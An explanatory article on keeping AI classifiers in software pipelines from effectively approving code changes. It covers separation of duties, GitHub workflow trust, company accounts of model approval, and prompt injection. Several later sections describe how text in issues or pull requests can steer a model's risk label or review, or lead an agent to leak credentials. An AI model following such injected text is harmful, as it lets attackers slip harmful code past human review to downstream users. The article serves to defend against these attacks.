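# Separating classification from approval in automated software pipelines that use AI models

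## The parts of an automated pipeline and the principle of separation of duties

Separating classification from approval is a design rule for software teams that use AI models to handle incoming work. A team that follows it may let a model sort problem reports, label proposed changes by risk, or choose who reviews them, but another party must approve a change before it takes effect. The rule applies separation of duties, an old principle from accounting and computer security under which no party can complete a sensitive action alone. Its supporters argue that a model's label alone should not put code into a product, because models misjudge some changes and can sometimes be steered by outsiders.

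An automated pipeline takes a proposed code change through sorting, testing, review, merging and release. Traditional pipelines run fixed scripts, but teams now also put agents in them, meaning language models that can use tools, for example to read files, run commands or post comments. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code, for workflow files, which list the steps GitHub should run automatically. In September 2026, the search found about 30,300 files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. One project may have several of these files, and some may be abandoned. Searching by name also doesn't distinguish models that only comment from models that can change code. The counts show that such pipelines are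 common, but not how many of them let a model approve anything.

### One change, from report to release

Suppose a stranger to an open-source project finds that its login page rejects some valid passwords and opens an issue, which is a public written report attached to the project. A triage classifier processes the title and text and assigns a label, such as a topic or a risk level. A router then selects, often from that label, which steps and reviewers the issue goes to next. The router may be a few lines of ordinary code that never process the issue's text, and it may only be able to add names to a list, but it still determines who looks at the issue.

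Nobody answers for a week, so she writes the fix herself. She creates a fork, which is a copy of the repository (the project's code and its history) under her own account. She edits the fork and opens a pull request, a proposal that the project accept her changes. The maintainers who run the project can then see her description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

Opening the pull request triggers a workflow, which GitHub runs on a temporary machine. GitHub issues it an access token, a credential that specifies what the machine may do. In an example from GitHub's documentation, a triage job that labels pull requests has a token that can read the repository's contents and write to pull requests. With that token, the job can label our contributor's pull request but cannot change the project's code.

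The trust GitHub gives a workflow depends on the event that started it. On the ordinary pull-request event, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed merge. When the proposal comes from a fork, an outsider controls that file, so GitHub restricts the run to a read-only token. A second event, `pull_request_target`, runs with the trust that GitHub otherwise reserves for events only collaborators can trigger, and GitHub describes it as useful for labelling and triage. A component that labels an outsider's proposal can therefore run with more trust than the one that tests the proposed code.

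The same inversion appears in the tools that agents get, where an agent that triages issues can have more power than one that reviews pull requests, although its job description suggests less. Isbarov and colleagues listed the configurations they tested, most of which were examples published by the companies that make the agents. Anthropic's example for reviewing pull requests limits the agent to viewing the change and commenting on it. Its example for issue triage does not restrict the agent's tools and lets any user trigger it, including users who cannot write to the repository. In both, the access token stays in the working folder after the machine has fetched the code.

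The reviewer, a person or model, then examines the change and reports findings. A model reviewer reads the description, the edited files and usually some of the surrounding code. It can post comments, and may be able to do more depending on its permissions.

The gate comes between review and merging, and is the point where the pipeline allows or refuses an action. On GitHub, for example, a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. This kind of gate checks records, such as the number of approvals and whether the tests passed, rather than the code itself, so any party that can write those records can make the gate allow a merge.

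Merging adds the change to the project's main line of code. A publisher, usually an automated job, then builds a new version and uploads it for other people to install. The publisher does not evaluate the code, but it is the most consequential component in the sequence because it holds the release credential. Isbarov and colleagues point out that in open-source software, a bad release reaches everyone downstream who installs it.

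### Judging, recommending, approving and executing

People use "approve" loosely for four different acts. Judging a change means forming a verdict on it. Recommending means passing that verdict to someone who may ignore it. Approving means giving an authorization that counts toward the gate's requirements, and executing means carrying out the merge or release.

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can perform the first three. GitHub explains that Copilot marks each comment in a pull request review as high, medium or low in severity, which is a judgement about a finding. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review now also includes an "approval assessment", which states whether Copilot considers the change ready to approve. By default the assessment is a recommendation and has no effect on whether anyone can merge. A team can change a setting to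 let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the number the project requires. The model and the code under review may be the same under either setting, with only the gate's treatment of the verdict changing. If the contributor then pushes new edits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

Some projects merge automatically once the gate opens, so approval and execution happen within seconds of each other, but they remain distinct acts. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring who holds power in systems of agents, gives the example of a bank where a case handler requests a payment, a reviewer approves it, and the outcome is money in the client's account. The paper counts the request and the approval as contributions toward the outcome, not as the outcome itself.

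"Approval" is also ambiguous, because a person can approve a workflow run without approving the change itself. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve the run before any job starts on an outsider's pull request. Isbarov and colleagues note that this is an effective barrier as long as the maintainer withholds consent, because the agent never starts. Once she consents, the agent reads the contribution exactly as it would have without her, and she has not decided whether the code should be merged. Approval authority here means the power to let a change take effect.

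### Where separation of duties comes from

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of these was separation of privilege. They wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that opens with a single key, and they credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this matters for computers. The owner can give the keys to different programs, organizations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

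That list includes accident and deception as well as betrayal, so the principle also covers a key-holder, whether a person or a program, that gets things wrong without meaning harm. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than laws, and thought that a design that broke one deserved a careful second look.

Twelve years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney described two methods that companies use to keep their records correct. Companies often care more about this than about secrecy, which military security had concentrated on. The first method is the well-formed transaction, which lets staff change the books only through set procedures that keep the books consistent. The second is separation of duty, which divides a process among several people. In a purchase, for example, different employees authorize the order, record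 the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so an employee who wants to pay a false invoice needs accomplices.

Clark and Wilson turned separation of duties into rules for computers. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure as sound may not run it. Their rules also require a procedure that takes in outside data to either convert it into a valid record or reject it. A pull request from a stranger is outside data. Their paper prompted an October 1987 workshop on integrity policy, whose proceedings appear in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

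Some practitioners found Clark and Wilson's rules too rigid. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty but still failed the rules. They also gave a real commercial example of *dynamic* separation of duty, which lets a person hold two roles provided she does not use both on the same item. A static policy would never let her hold both. GitHub applies something like the dynamic version to Copilot. It in effect treats a developer who asks Copilot to create a pull request as one of the code's authors. She may approve the pull request, but her approval does not count toward the required number, and someone else must approve it before the change can go in.

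*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers separation of duties in control AC-5. The control requires organizations to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and then define access permissions to match. The aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". For example, staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organization has to consider those systems together. This is relevant to pipelines because the label, the approval and the release credential may be in three different products.

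AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", while the next control, AC-6 on least privilege, explicitly includes processes that act on behalf of users. Applying AC-5 to a language model therefore requires reading it slightly more broadly, as Saltzer and Schroeder in effect did with the same principle in 1975 when they allowed programs to hold keys. NIST did not list AC-5 among the controls changed in its minor update of August 2025.

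### Least privilege, redundancy and job titles

Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. It is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, and its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. GitHub recommends it for the tokens of workflows that run on the more trusted event. Least privilege does not ensure separation of duties. A publisher whose token permits only publishing satisfies least privilege, but it can ship a bad version alone if nobody else has to agree before it publishes. Separation can also exist without least privilege, as when two administrators hold every permission in the company but must both sign each release.

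Chen and colleagues put numbers on this difference. For each outcome in a fixed list they work out the smallest group of participants that can bring it about. *System Authority* is the share of the list that a configuration can bring about at all, and *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest group across those outcomes. Their list has 599 entries, such as deleting a file outside the working folder. In the two modes of OpenAI's Codex that involve approvals, 597 outcomes were possible. The assistant could achieve 318 of them by itself and needed a second party for the other 279, which gives

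(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47.

In Full Access mode, all 599 operations were possible and the assistant could do each one alone, so the average number of participants fell to exactly 1, although the range of possible operations barely changed. The list covers agents' general operations and is not a study of merging pull requests. The measure also counts a language model the same as a person, and in one of the two Codex modes the second party is a language model.

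Redundancy is easy to mistake for separation of duties because both add a second component. An engineer runs two copies of a server so that either can keep the service running if the other fails. Applying the same arrangement to approvers weakens control, because a change that either of two models can approve has two ways to get through instead of one. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*, and they found it in the helper agents that a Codex assistant can start. Each helper held the same authority as its parent, so adding helpers did not increase the number of parties required for any outcome.

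Redundant checks in series work better, since a change must pass both. NIST also has a control for this, covering filters that inspect data as it crosses from one security domain to another. It calls for redundant filters that are independent, meaning they have different code bases, use different supporting libraries and run in separate processes. Two filters still do not provide separation of duties if one administrator or agent can switch off both.

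Giving several copies of a model different job titles in their prompts can improve the answers. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, set up a Planner, an Executor and a Critic to answer multiple-choice questions in sequence. In three of the eight arrangements, a single model filled all three roles. On one set of exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.7% alone, 57.4% as three copies in a row, and 77.2% when the copies also followed a structured handover. On a set of logic questions, the gain was much smaller, from 67.5% alone to about 71% with or without the handover.

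Barrak's program took the Critic's answer as final whenever there was one, and the Planner and Executor could not block it. The roles divided the labour but left one stage in sole control of the result, so they did not separate duties. In a real pipeline, separation depends on which credentials each component holds and whether any one component could complete the sensitive action with those alone. Writing "you are the security reviewer" in a model's prompt does not change either of these.

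### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A check on a change, whether done by a person or a model, can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful changes it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless changes it blocks.

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether existing simulators could predict which prompt injection attacks work in a live pipeline. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. They compared predictions with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 worked and 55 failed. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators, produced the following results.

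| | Attack works in the live pipeline | Attack fails in the live pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo predicts success | 4 | 8 |
| AgentDojo predicts failure | 10 | 47 |

If the working attacks are counted as the harmful items, the miss rate is 10 out of 14 (71.4%) and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 55 (14.5%). Isbarov and colleagues give a 95% interval of 45.4% to 88.3% for the miss rate, which is wide because there were only 14 working attacks.

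Each rate has its own denominator, and a single accuracy figure that combines them can badly mislead. The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that the attack would fail in all 69 combinations, so they missed every working attack and raised no false alarms. Yet they agreed with the live results in 55 of the 69 cases (79.7%), while AgentDojo agreed in only 51 (73.9%). Isbarov and colleagues stress that these simulators were not designed for pipelines, so the figures don't measure their quality. Similarly, if one change in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

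The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A contributor whose harmless fix gets stuck will complain, and someone will look into it, but a harmful change that passes looks like every other change that passed. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same difference in access rules, where a mistake that refuses permission shows up quickly but one that grants it may go unnoticed in normal use.

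## When a classification amounts to an approval

A label that removes a later check is in effect an approval, even if the team describes the classifier as a sorting tool. Suppose the project that received the login fix merges low-risk changes without review. If its triage classifier labels the fix low-risk, the project merges it without anyone clicking "approve", and the label is the last judgement on the change before it takes effect.

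One way to test whether a classification amounts to an approval is to identify the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome, as Chen and colleagues do. When a person reviews every change, the author and the reviewer can together get a change merged. Once low-risk changes skip review, the author and the classifier can do so without the reviewer. If text in the author's change can steer the classifier's label, she can get the change merged without anyone else's agreement, even though the group still has two members and the pipeline looks as well separated as before.

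Some companies openly connect the label to the approval. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published by the web-hosting company in April 2026, describes a model that labels each pull request (PR) HIGH or LOW risk. A LOW label triggers an approval that satisfies the repository's protection rules, and a HIGH label leads to a warning and human review. The model can only choose between the two labels, which Vercel presents as a safety feature. This stops the model from running commands or opening files, but a LOW label still lets code into the product without human review.

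Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives even more of the process to one agent. Its ready-made prompt *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers* asks an agent to rate a change's risk, decide whether anyone needs to review it, choose up to two reviewers, and approve it if the risk is low. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined the documentation of a similar Cursor product, which approves changes below a risk threshold that someone sets in advance. They found that these approvals look the same in the project's records as approvals from a person who read the change. Cursor's terms of service still make the user responsible for evaluating what the tool suggests.

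Labeling can amount to approval even without AI. Red Hat (2025) describes an auto-merger that relies on labels to flag pull requests with missing tests or reviews. In a system like that, a pull request without such a label is in effect approved.

### The argument in six premises

The case against letting a label remove a check runs as follows.

1. The classifier must read text that outsiders write.
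2. That text can steer the label.
3. The classifier also mislabels some changes when nobody is trying to fool it.
4. If a low-risk label lowers scrutiny, either failure can turn a harmful change into an accepted one.
5. A separate check would catch some of those changes.
6. The separate check costs little enough to be worth having.

So a label alone should not let a change skip the separate check.

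The argument doesn't need all of the first three premises. A team that somehow eliminated prompt injection would still have ordinary mislabelling, which is enough for the fourth premise to apply. The argument depends more on the fifth and sixth premises, because a team has no reason to keep a check that catches nothing or that takes more money or time than it has. Experiments on models are relevant to premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. The fourth depends on how the pipeline works, and the sixth depends on prices and people's time.

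The fourth premise is too strong if it means that every harmful change with a low-risk label takes effect. Automated tests usually still run, and many teams release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. Some teams also give people a chance to intervene. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk changes without a human reviewer. After RADAR approves a bot's change, it waits for a set period in which a person can still reject the change, though the delay only works as a check if someone looks at the change during that time.

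The same problem arises even when a person always clicks the merge button. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, calls this click the "trust anchor" of the system at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. Stark adds that engineers now merge immediately because the agent's approval arrives while they still have the change in mind. This suggests that the person merging is often the author. In that case, the click shows who is accountable for the change, but the agent is the only reviewer.

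When a low-risk label removes a check, it lets through the harmful changes that the check would have caught and the remaining checks miss. The number of these changes depends on the pipeline's design.

### Three designs for the same thousand changes

A hypothetical project receives 1,000 changes, 10 of them harmful. Its classifier labels 70% of the harmless changes and 10% of the harmful ones as low-risk. Its reviewers miss 20% of the harmful changes they examine.

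Design A has a fast lane that lets changes labeled low-risk skip review. The classifier sends 693 harmless changes and 1 harmful change through it, leaving 306 to review. Nine of those are harmful and the reviewers miss 1.8 of them on average, so Design A merges 2.8 harmful changes in all. Design B reviews all 1,000 changes, using the label only to decide which come first, and merges 2 harmful changes.

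Design C keeps the fast lane, but a change skips review only if it gets a low-risk label and its file paths (the names and folders of the files it edits) satisfy a fixed rule. Half the harmless changes satisfy this rule, but only one in ten harmful changes does.

Now suppose that whoever writes the harmful changes can control their labels but not the review.

| Design | Reviews | Harmful merges, ordinary errors | Harmful merges, attacker controls the label |
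|---|---|---|---|
| A: low-risk changes skip review | about 306 | 2.8 | 10 |
| B: label only orders the queue | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| C: fixed path rule limits the fast lane | about 650 | about 2.1 | 2.8 |

One formula covers all three designs. If *e* is the share of harmful changes that may use the fast lane, and *f* is the share of those that get a low-risk label, then

harmful merges = 10 × [*ef* + (1 − *ef*) × 0.2] = 2 + 8*ef*.

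An attacker who controls the label raises *f* from 0.1 to 1. In Design A, where *e* is 1, the total rises from 2.8 to 10. In Design B, *e* is zero, so the label makes no difference. In Design C, *e* is 0.1, so an attacker who fully controls the classifier does no more damage than its ordinary errors do in Design A.

Design C's figures assume that attackers don't adapt. The one-in-ten share applies to harmful changes written without the path rule in mind, but an attacker who knows which paths qualify will try to use them. If an attacker could fit all ten harmful changes inside the eligible paths, C would merge all ten, just as A does. The path rule therefore has to exclude every place where a change could do serious damage, which is easier to ensure when an eligible folder holds help pages than when it holds shared code.

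Design B's total stays at 2 only because the attacker controls the label but not the review. If the reviewer is a model that reads the same text as the classifier, the same attack may influence both the label and the review.

### Priority, reviewers, tests and triggers

Many labels don't remove review outright, and it is less obvious whether they amount to approvals.

A priority label leaves every change in the queue, which is safe as long as reviewers reach the end of it. If the reviewers in the example can handle only 306 changes and the team merges the rest when a deadline arrives, Design B becomes Design A, even though the label's official meaning hasn't changed. For incoming problem reports, the danger is instead that a low priority can leave a report of a real vulnerability unread for weeks.

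A label that determines who reviews a change can amount to a partial approval. For example, a low-risk label might send changes to a reviewer who knows little about security and misses 5 in 10 harmful changes, instead of one who misses 2 in 10. An attacker who controls the label can then get more harmful changes merged, even though the team can truthfully report that it reviewed everything.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, varies its reviewers in this way but uses fixed thresholds to sort each change before any model runs. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system of AI reviewers, and sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) summarizes how the system assigns them. A change of up to 10 lines gets a coordinating model and one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines gets at least seven specialists.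 Security-sensitive files always get the full set of reviewers. Persuasive text in a change cannot lower its line count, although an author can still split a large change into small ones.

However, size is a questionable measure of risk. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, which describes a system at the data backup company Rewind, North (2026) points out that a 12-line change to a database can lock a table of fifty million rows and take the product down, whereas 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may carry almost no risk. Cloudflare's rule for sensitive files covers some of the dangerous small changes, but only where someone has listed the path.

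When labels determine which tests run, the approval step has to treat a missing result as either a pass or a failure. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a product that does both, depending on why the result is missing. If another of Cursor's AI reviewers has started to check the latest version of a change, the approving agent waits about eight minutes and won't approve if the check is still running. If that reviewer never started, or skipped the version, the agent decides without its findings. A setting or label that prevents a check from starting can therefore do more to get a change approved than one that only slows the check down.

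A label can trigger another workflow. If a team starts a release whenever a change gets the label "ready", applying the label is the release decision. The second workflow may hold a credential that the classifier never had, so someone who checked only the classifier's own permissions would not see that it can start a release.

### A label may add scrutiny but not remove it

These cases suggest that a model's label should be allowed to add scrutiny to a change but not to remove any. A high-risk label can trigger a second review or a longer series of tests. A low-risk label can move a change later in the queue, but the change still gets the standard review.

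The rule needs a baseline that does not depend on the label. Otherwise a team could satisfy the rule's wording without changing Design A, by describing it as merging everything by default and adding review when a change is labeled high-risk. A reasonable baseline is how a change would be handled if the classifier were switched off. At Vercel, a change goes to a human reviewer if the model fails or returns an invalid answer, so a LOW label there clearly removes scrutiny.

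Adding scrutiny can also do harm, though mostly by causing delay. Someone who can get hundreds of harmless changes labelled high-risk can keep the specialists busy for days.

Reviewers may also pay less attention to a change with a reassuring label. Google Cloud describes giving its reviewers an AI-generated guide to each change, with a risk assessment and a list of what might break, to help them focus. This is close to Design B and formally complies with the rule. But if reviewers skim changes labeled low-risk and miss half of the harmful ones, the label has reduced scrutiny without anyone changing a setting. A team could test for this by hiding the label from reviewers on a random sample of changes.

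The rule is too strict for changes that barely need checking, such as a spelling correction on a help page, but it doesn't forbid every unreviewed merge. Meta uses programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as reorganizing import statements. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta can vet such a program once and then accept its edits without reviewing each one. The add-only rule doesn't apply to these edits because no model judges them to be safe. If a language model generates the edits, Meta checks every one because the output can vary.

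For other small changes, a weaker rule seems more sensible. A label may remove scrutiny, but only within limits that neither the classifier nor the author of the code can change. Tools for this approach, Design C, already exist. GitHub lets repository administrators choose which file paths its Copilot assistant may approve. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a separate setting that requires approval from a named team for particular files or folders. cubic, a vendor of AI code review, advises customers to add never-approve rules for sensitive paths and to run its approver in a "shadow" mode before its decisions take effect.

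The rules for automatic approval need protection too, since a change could otherwise loosen the rules used to judge it. Cursor's agent ignores policy edits in the change it is reviewing and uses the version already in the project, or requests human review if it can't find one. On Cursor's Team plan, though, every team member can edit the agent's configuration. Ona is stricter. Its Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any edit to the criteria or the agent's prompt, and Ona counts replacing the model as a material change to the policy.

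### Organizations that let models approve changes

Several companies have published accounts of letting models approve low-risk changes. Most of these companies combine the model's judgement with rules that it can't override.

At Rewind, a dozen or more specialized AI reviewers examine each change and report findings, and a short piece of ordinary code turns those findings into a decision. That code follows a policy file listing paths that always need a human, including paths for authentication, secrets and the rules about who may approve future changes. People checked the list separately for each repository. If an agent wrote the change, a person must also merge it.

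The rules in Meta's RADAR system depend on where a change comes from. A machine-learning model ranks changes by their predicted chance of causing an incident. For changes that people write, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For changes from AI tools, the safest 20% qualify, rising to 50% for sets of AI instructions with a good safety record. Each set needs 60 days without a production incident before its changes can qualify. A language model then reads the code, and it must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find no sign of risk. RADAR excludes open-source code and code that falls under US financial-reporting law. One organization within Meta has relaxed the risk cutoff for bots so far that it effectively relies on the language model's review instead.

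Two other accounts give less detail about fixed boundaries. Intercom, a customer-service software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it uses separate agents to check a change's purpose, logic and safety, and that its system does not approve large changes. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes rules at the messaging company Customer.io that first rate a change's complexity, then raise the rating if the change touches areas such as encryption or permissions. Good tests can increase the system's confidence in a change but can't lower the complexity rating.

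| Account | Main limits on model approval | Extent of model approval | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues (Meta) | Risk cutoff, model review, excluded code | 331,720 changes merged of 535,290 reviewed | Reverts at 1/3 and incidents at 1/50 the rate of other changes |
| Vercel | LOW label, under 100 files, no protected paths, trusted author | 58% of changes in one repository | No reverts in 671 unreviewed merges |
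| North (Rewind) | No serious finding, no listed path, under about 10,000 lines | About 40% of changes | No linked reverts or incidents in the first two weeks |
| Stark (Ona) | Under 1,000 lines; no database, infrastructure, login or audit-log changes | Not given | Median wait for approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes |
| Intercom | Small changes that pass the agents' checks | Over 19% of changes | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes |
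| Bates (Customer.io) | Complexity and risk thresholds | Over 60% of changes | No production incidents in about 500 approvals |

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for safety than they look. Meta compared changes it had selected for low risk with all the others. If the risk score works, the selected changes would have a lower incident rate whether or not anyone reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that experts examined the incidents and deemed none to have been "detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that human review would not have caught them. If so, that would be better evidence for skipping review than the 1/50 figure.

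Vercel's data comes closer to the right comparison. The company later reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that engineers chose to have reviewed, and none of the 671 that skipped review. But the engineers may have picked the changes that worried them.

The samples are also small. In the invented example, Design A's fast lane contains one harmful change in 694. At that rate, a run of 671 changes would include no harmful ones about 38% of the time, so Vercel's clean record is not enough to distinguish its system from Design A. Bates's 500 approvals would include no harmful changes about 49% of the time at the same rate. Vercel calculates an upper limit of 0.6% for its revert rate, which would be about four changes in a fast lane of this size.

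Reverts are also an incomplete measure of harm, because a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem. A change that introduces a hidden weakness could stay in the product for months and count as a success.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, so they aren't direct evidence about approval, and the two groups may have contained very different kinds of work. Intercom also notes that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages, but that would be expected if people had been approving nearly everything.

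None of these accounts includes a test against a determined attacker. Most of the changes came from employees or the company's own bots, and Vercel sensibly never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, whatever the label. At worst, a successful attack could send a harmful change from a trusted account live without review, anywhere outside the protected paths. Vercel's claim that the worst outcome is "one low-risk PR" approved automatically can't be right, because the attack consists of getting a risky change labelled LOW. By Vercel's figures, the classifier already labels about 8% of security changes LOW without an attack.

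### What the separate check costs

The strongest argument for fast lanes is the time they save. At Vercel, changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged, and over half of the human approvals had no comments. After the company stopped requiring review for low-risk changes, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk ones fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Bates reports that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for the changes the AI approved. Adams and colleagues report that time in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

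The invented example supports this complaint. Design B requires 694 more reviews than Design A, and with no attacker those extra reviews prevent only 0.8 harmful merges, or about one for every 870 reviews. At ten minutes a review, engineers would spend around 145 hours to stop one harmful change, mostly on harmless changes. If attackers control the label, the figure falls to about 88 reviews, or 15 hours. Whether Design B is worth using therefore depends mainly on how likely an attack is and how much damage one harmful change could do.

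Design C has a much better ratio of reviews saved to harmful changes let through. Moving from B to C saves about 347 reviews and, without an attack, lets through only 0.08 more harmful changes, so reviewers would have to do over 4,000 such reviews to stop one harmful change.

Reviewing everything may also make the reviews worse. Salesforce found that as the volume of code grew, the time its engineers spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or even fell. It took this as a sign that the engineers had stopped engaging with those changes. The result for Design B depends on reviewers being as careful with 1,000 changes as with 306. If the smaller load in Design A cut the reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 11%, A would merge 2 harmful changes, as many as B, with less than a third of the reviews. Vercel has some evidence of such an effect. Its reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of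 high-risk changes after the switch, compared with 6.3% before, although the share they approved with hardly a look stayed about the same. But more careful reviewers don't help Design A against an attacker who controls the label, because they never see the harmful changes.

Teams can reduce some of the delay without removing the check. Google Cloud's reviewers can approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids a 12-hour wait for a colleague in another time zone. Meta lets some human-written changes merge immediately and has a person review them afterwards. This saves waiting time but not reviewing time, and a harmful change can go live before anyone reads it.

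A model can do the separate check for far less than a person would cost. North reports an average of $0.73 per change for Rewind's whole group of AI reviewers. At Cloudflare, according to a summary on daily.dev, the median AI review cost $0.98 and took 3 minutes 39 seconds across 131,246 runs. At these prices, a model could review all 694 fast-lane changes in the example for less than $700. The last premise is therefore easy to accept if the separate check is another model, but much harder if a person has to read every change. In that case, a busy team could reasonably reject the premise for the kinds of change that Design C lets through.

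*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also argues for matching review to risk. High-risk changes would get independent code analysis, tests and review by the code's owners, while documentation would get much less. But the paper raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. The same question applies when one model labels a change and another reviews it. Even a cheap second model is worth paying for only if it catches harmful changes that the first one labelled low-risk.

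## Untrusted text and the models that read it

An attacker who can choose a classifier's label can fast-track every harmful change. How realistic this attack is depends on how reliably text in an issue or pull request can change a model's output. Isbarov and colleagues recount that researchers showed in 2022 that people could hijack a language model through the text they typed into it. A year later, others did so indirectly, by leaving text in material that the model would later read for someone else. Prompt injection in a pipeline is nearly always indirect. For example, a stranger who reports a broken login page writes most of the text that the triage classifier reads, without ever using the classifier directly.

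### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives its instructions and the text it works on as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a triage job, the sequence might start with the project's instructions and list of labels and end with a stranger's report. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence, so an instruction in the report can affect the prediction just as one from the project can.

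Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that language models have no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and its conclusion that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises teams to plan for a risk that remains whatever product they buy. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs", says the NCSC author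 quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the sequence in tags that identify it as, for example, the user's request or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to treat the parts differently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) investigates why this often fails. It describes probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. The probes were built from identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so they could only detect the tags. When the style of a text conflicted with its tag, the model mostly followed the style, and injected text gained the privileges of the role it imitated. The position of the text and plain statements about who was speaking also affected the role the model assigned. If this explanation is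 right, a tag is only one clue to where a text came from, and an attacker controls several of the others.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows instructions in a stranger's text does little damage unless it has permissions that the stranger lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a program without AI. The problem arose about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

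Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the folder that held the statistics file. The same folder held the billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

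No component broke its rules. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler, which had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. An agent that triages issues is in much the same position. It works on a stranger's text with the project's access token, and when it posts a comment, GitHub checks the agent's permissions, not the stranger's.

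Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file and could not have given one for the billing records. This works because a compiler writes statistics and debugging output at different points in its code, so a programmer can attach a different authority to each. A model, however, generates every tool request from the whole sequence of text, so a programmer has no point in the code at which to attach the stranger's authority to only the requests the stranger caused.

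According to The Record, the NCSC considers prompt injection a confused-deputy problem that the traditional fixes don't solve. A designer can still limit the agent's total authority. The NCSC suggests estimating the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Steered actions and steered judgements

That test works well for a steered action, in which the agent uses a tool on the attacker's behalf, for example by copying a credential into a public comment. It works less well for a steered judgement, in which the agent does only what its job requires but reaches the verdict the attacker wants. The Record describes an example from the NCSC in which a system that screens job applications approves a candidate because of hidden text in the CV. In a pipeline, the equivalent is a review that misses a flaw or a label that understates a risk.

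Permissions are much better at limiting an agent's actions than its judgements. An agent that has no access to a credential can't leak it. But an agent with permission to post reviews can post a misleading one, and no permission is narrow enough to allow only accurate reviews. Actions steered by untrusted text also tend to leave evidence, such as an access token in a comment, whereas a review that omits a flaw looks like any other review that found nothing.

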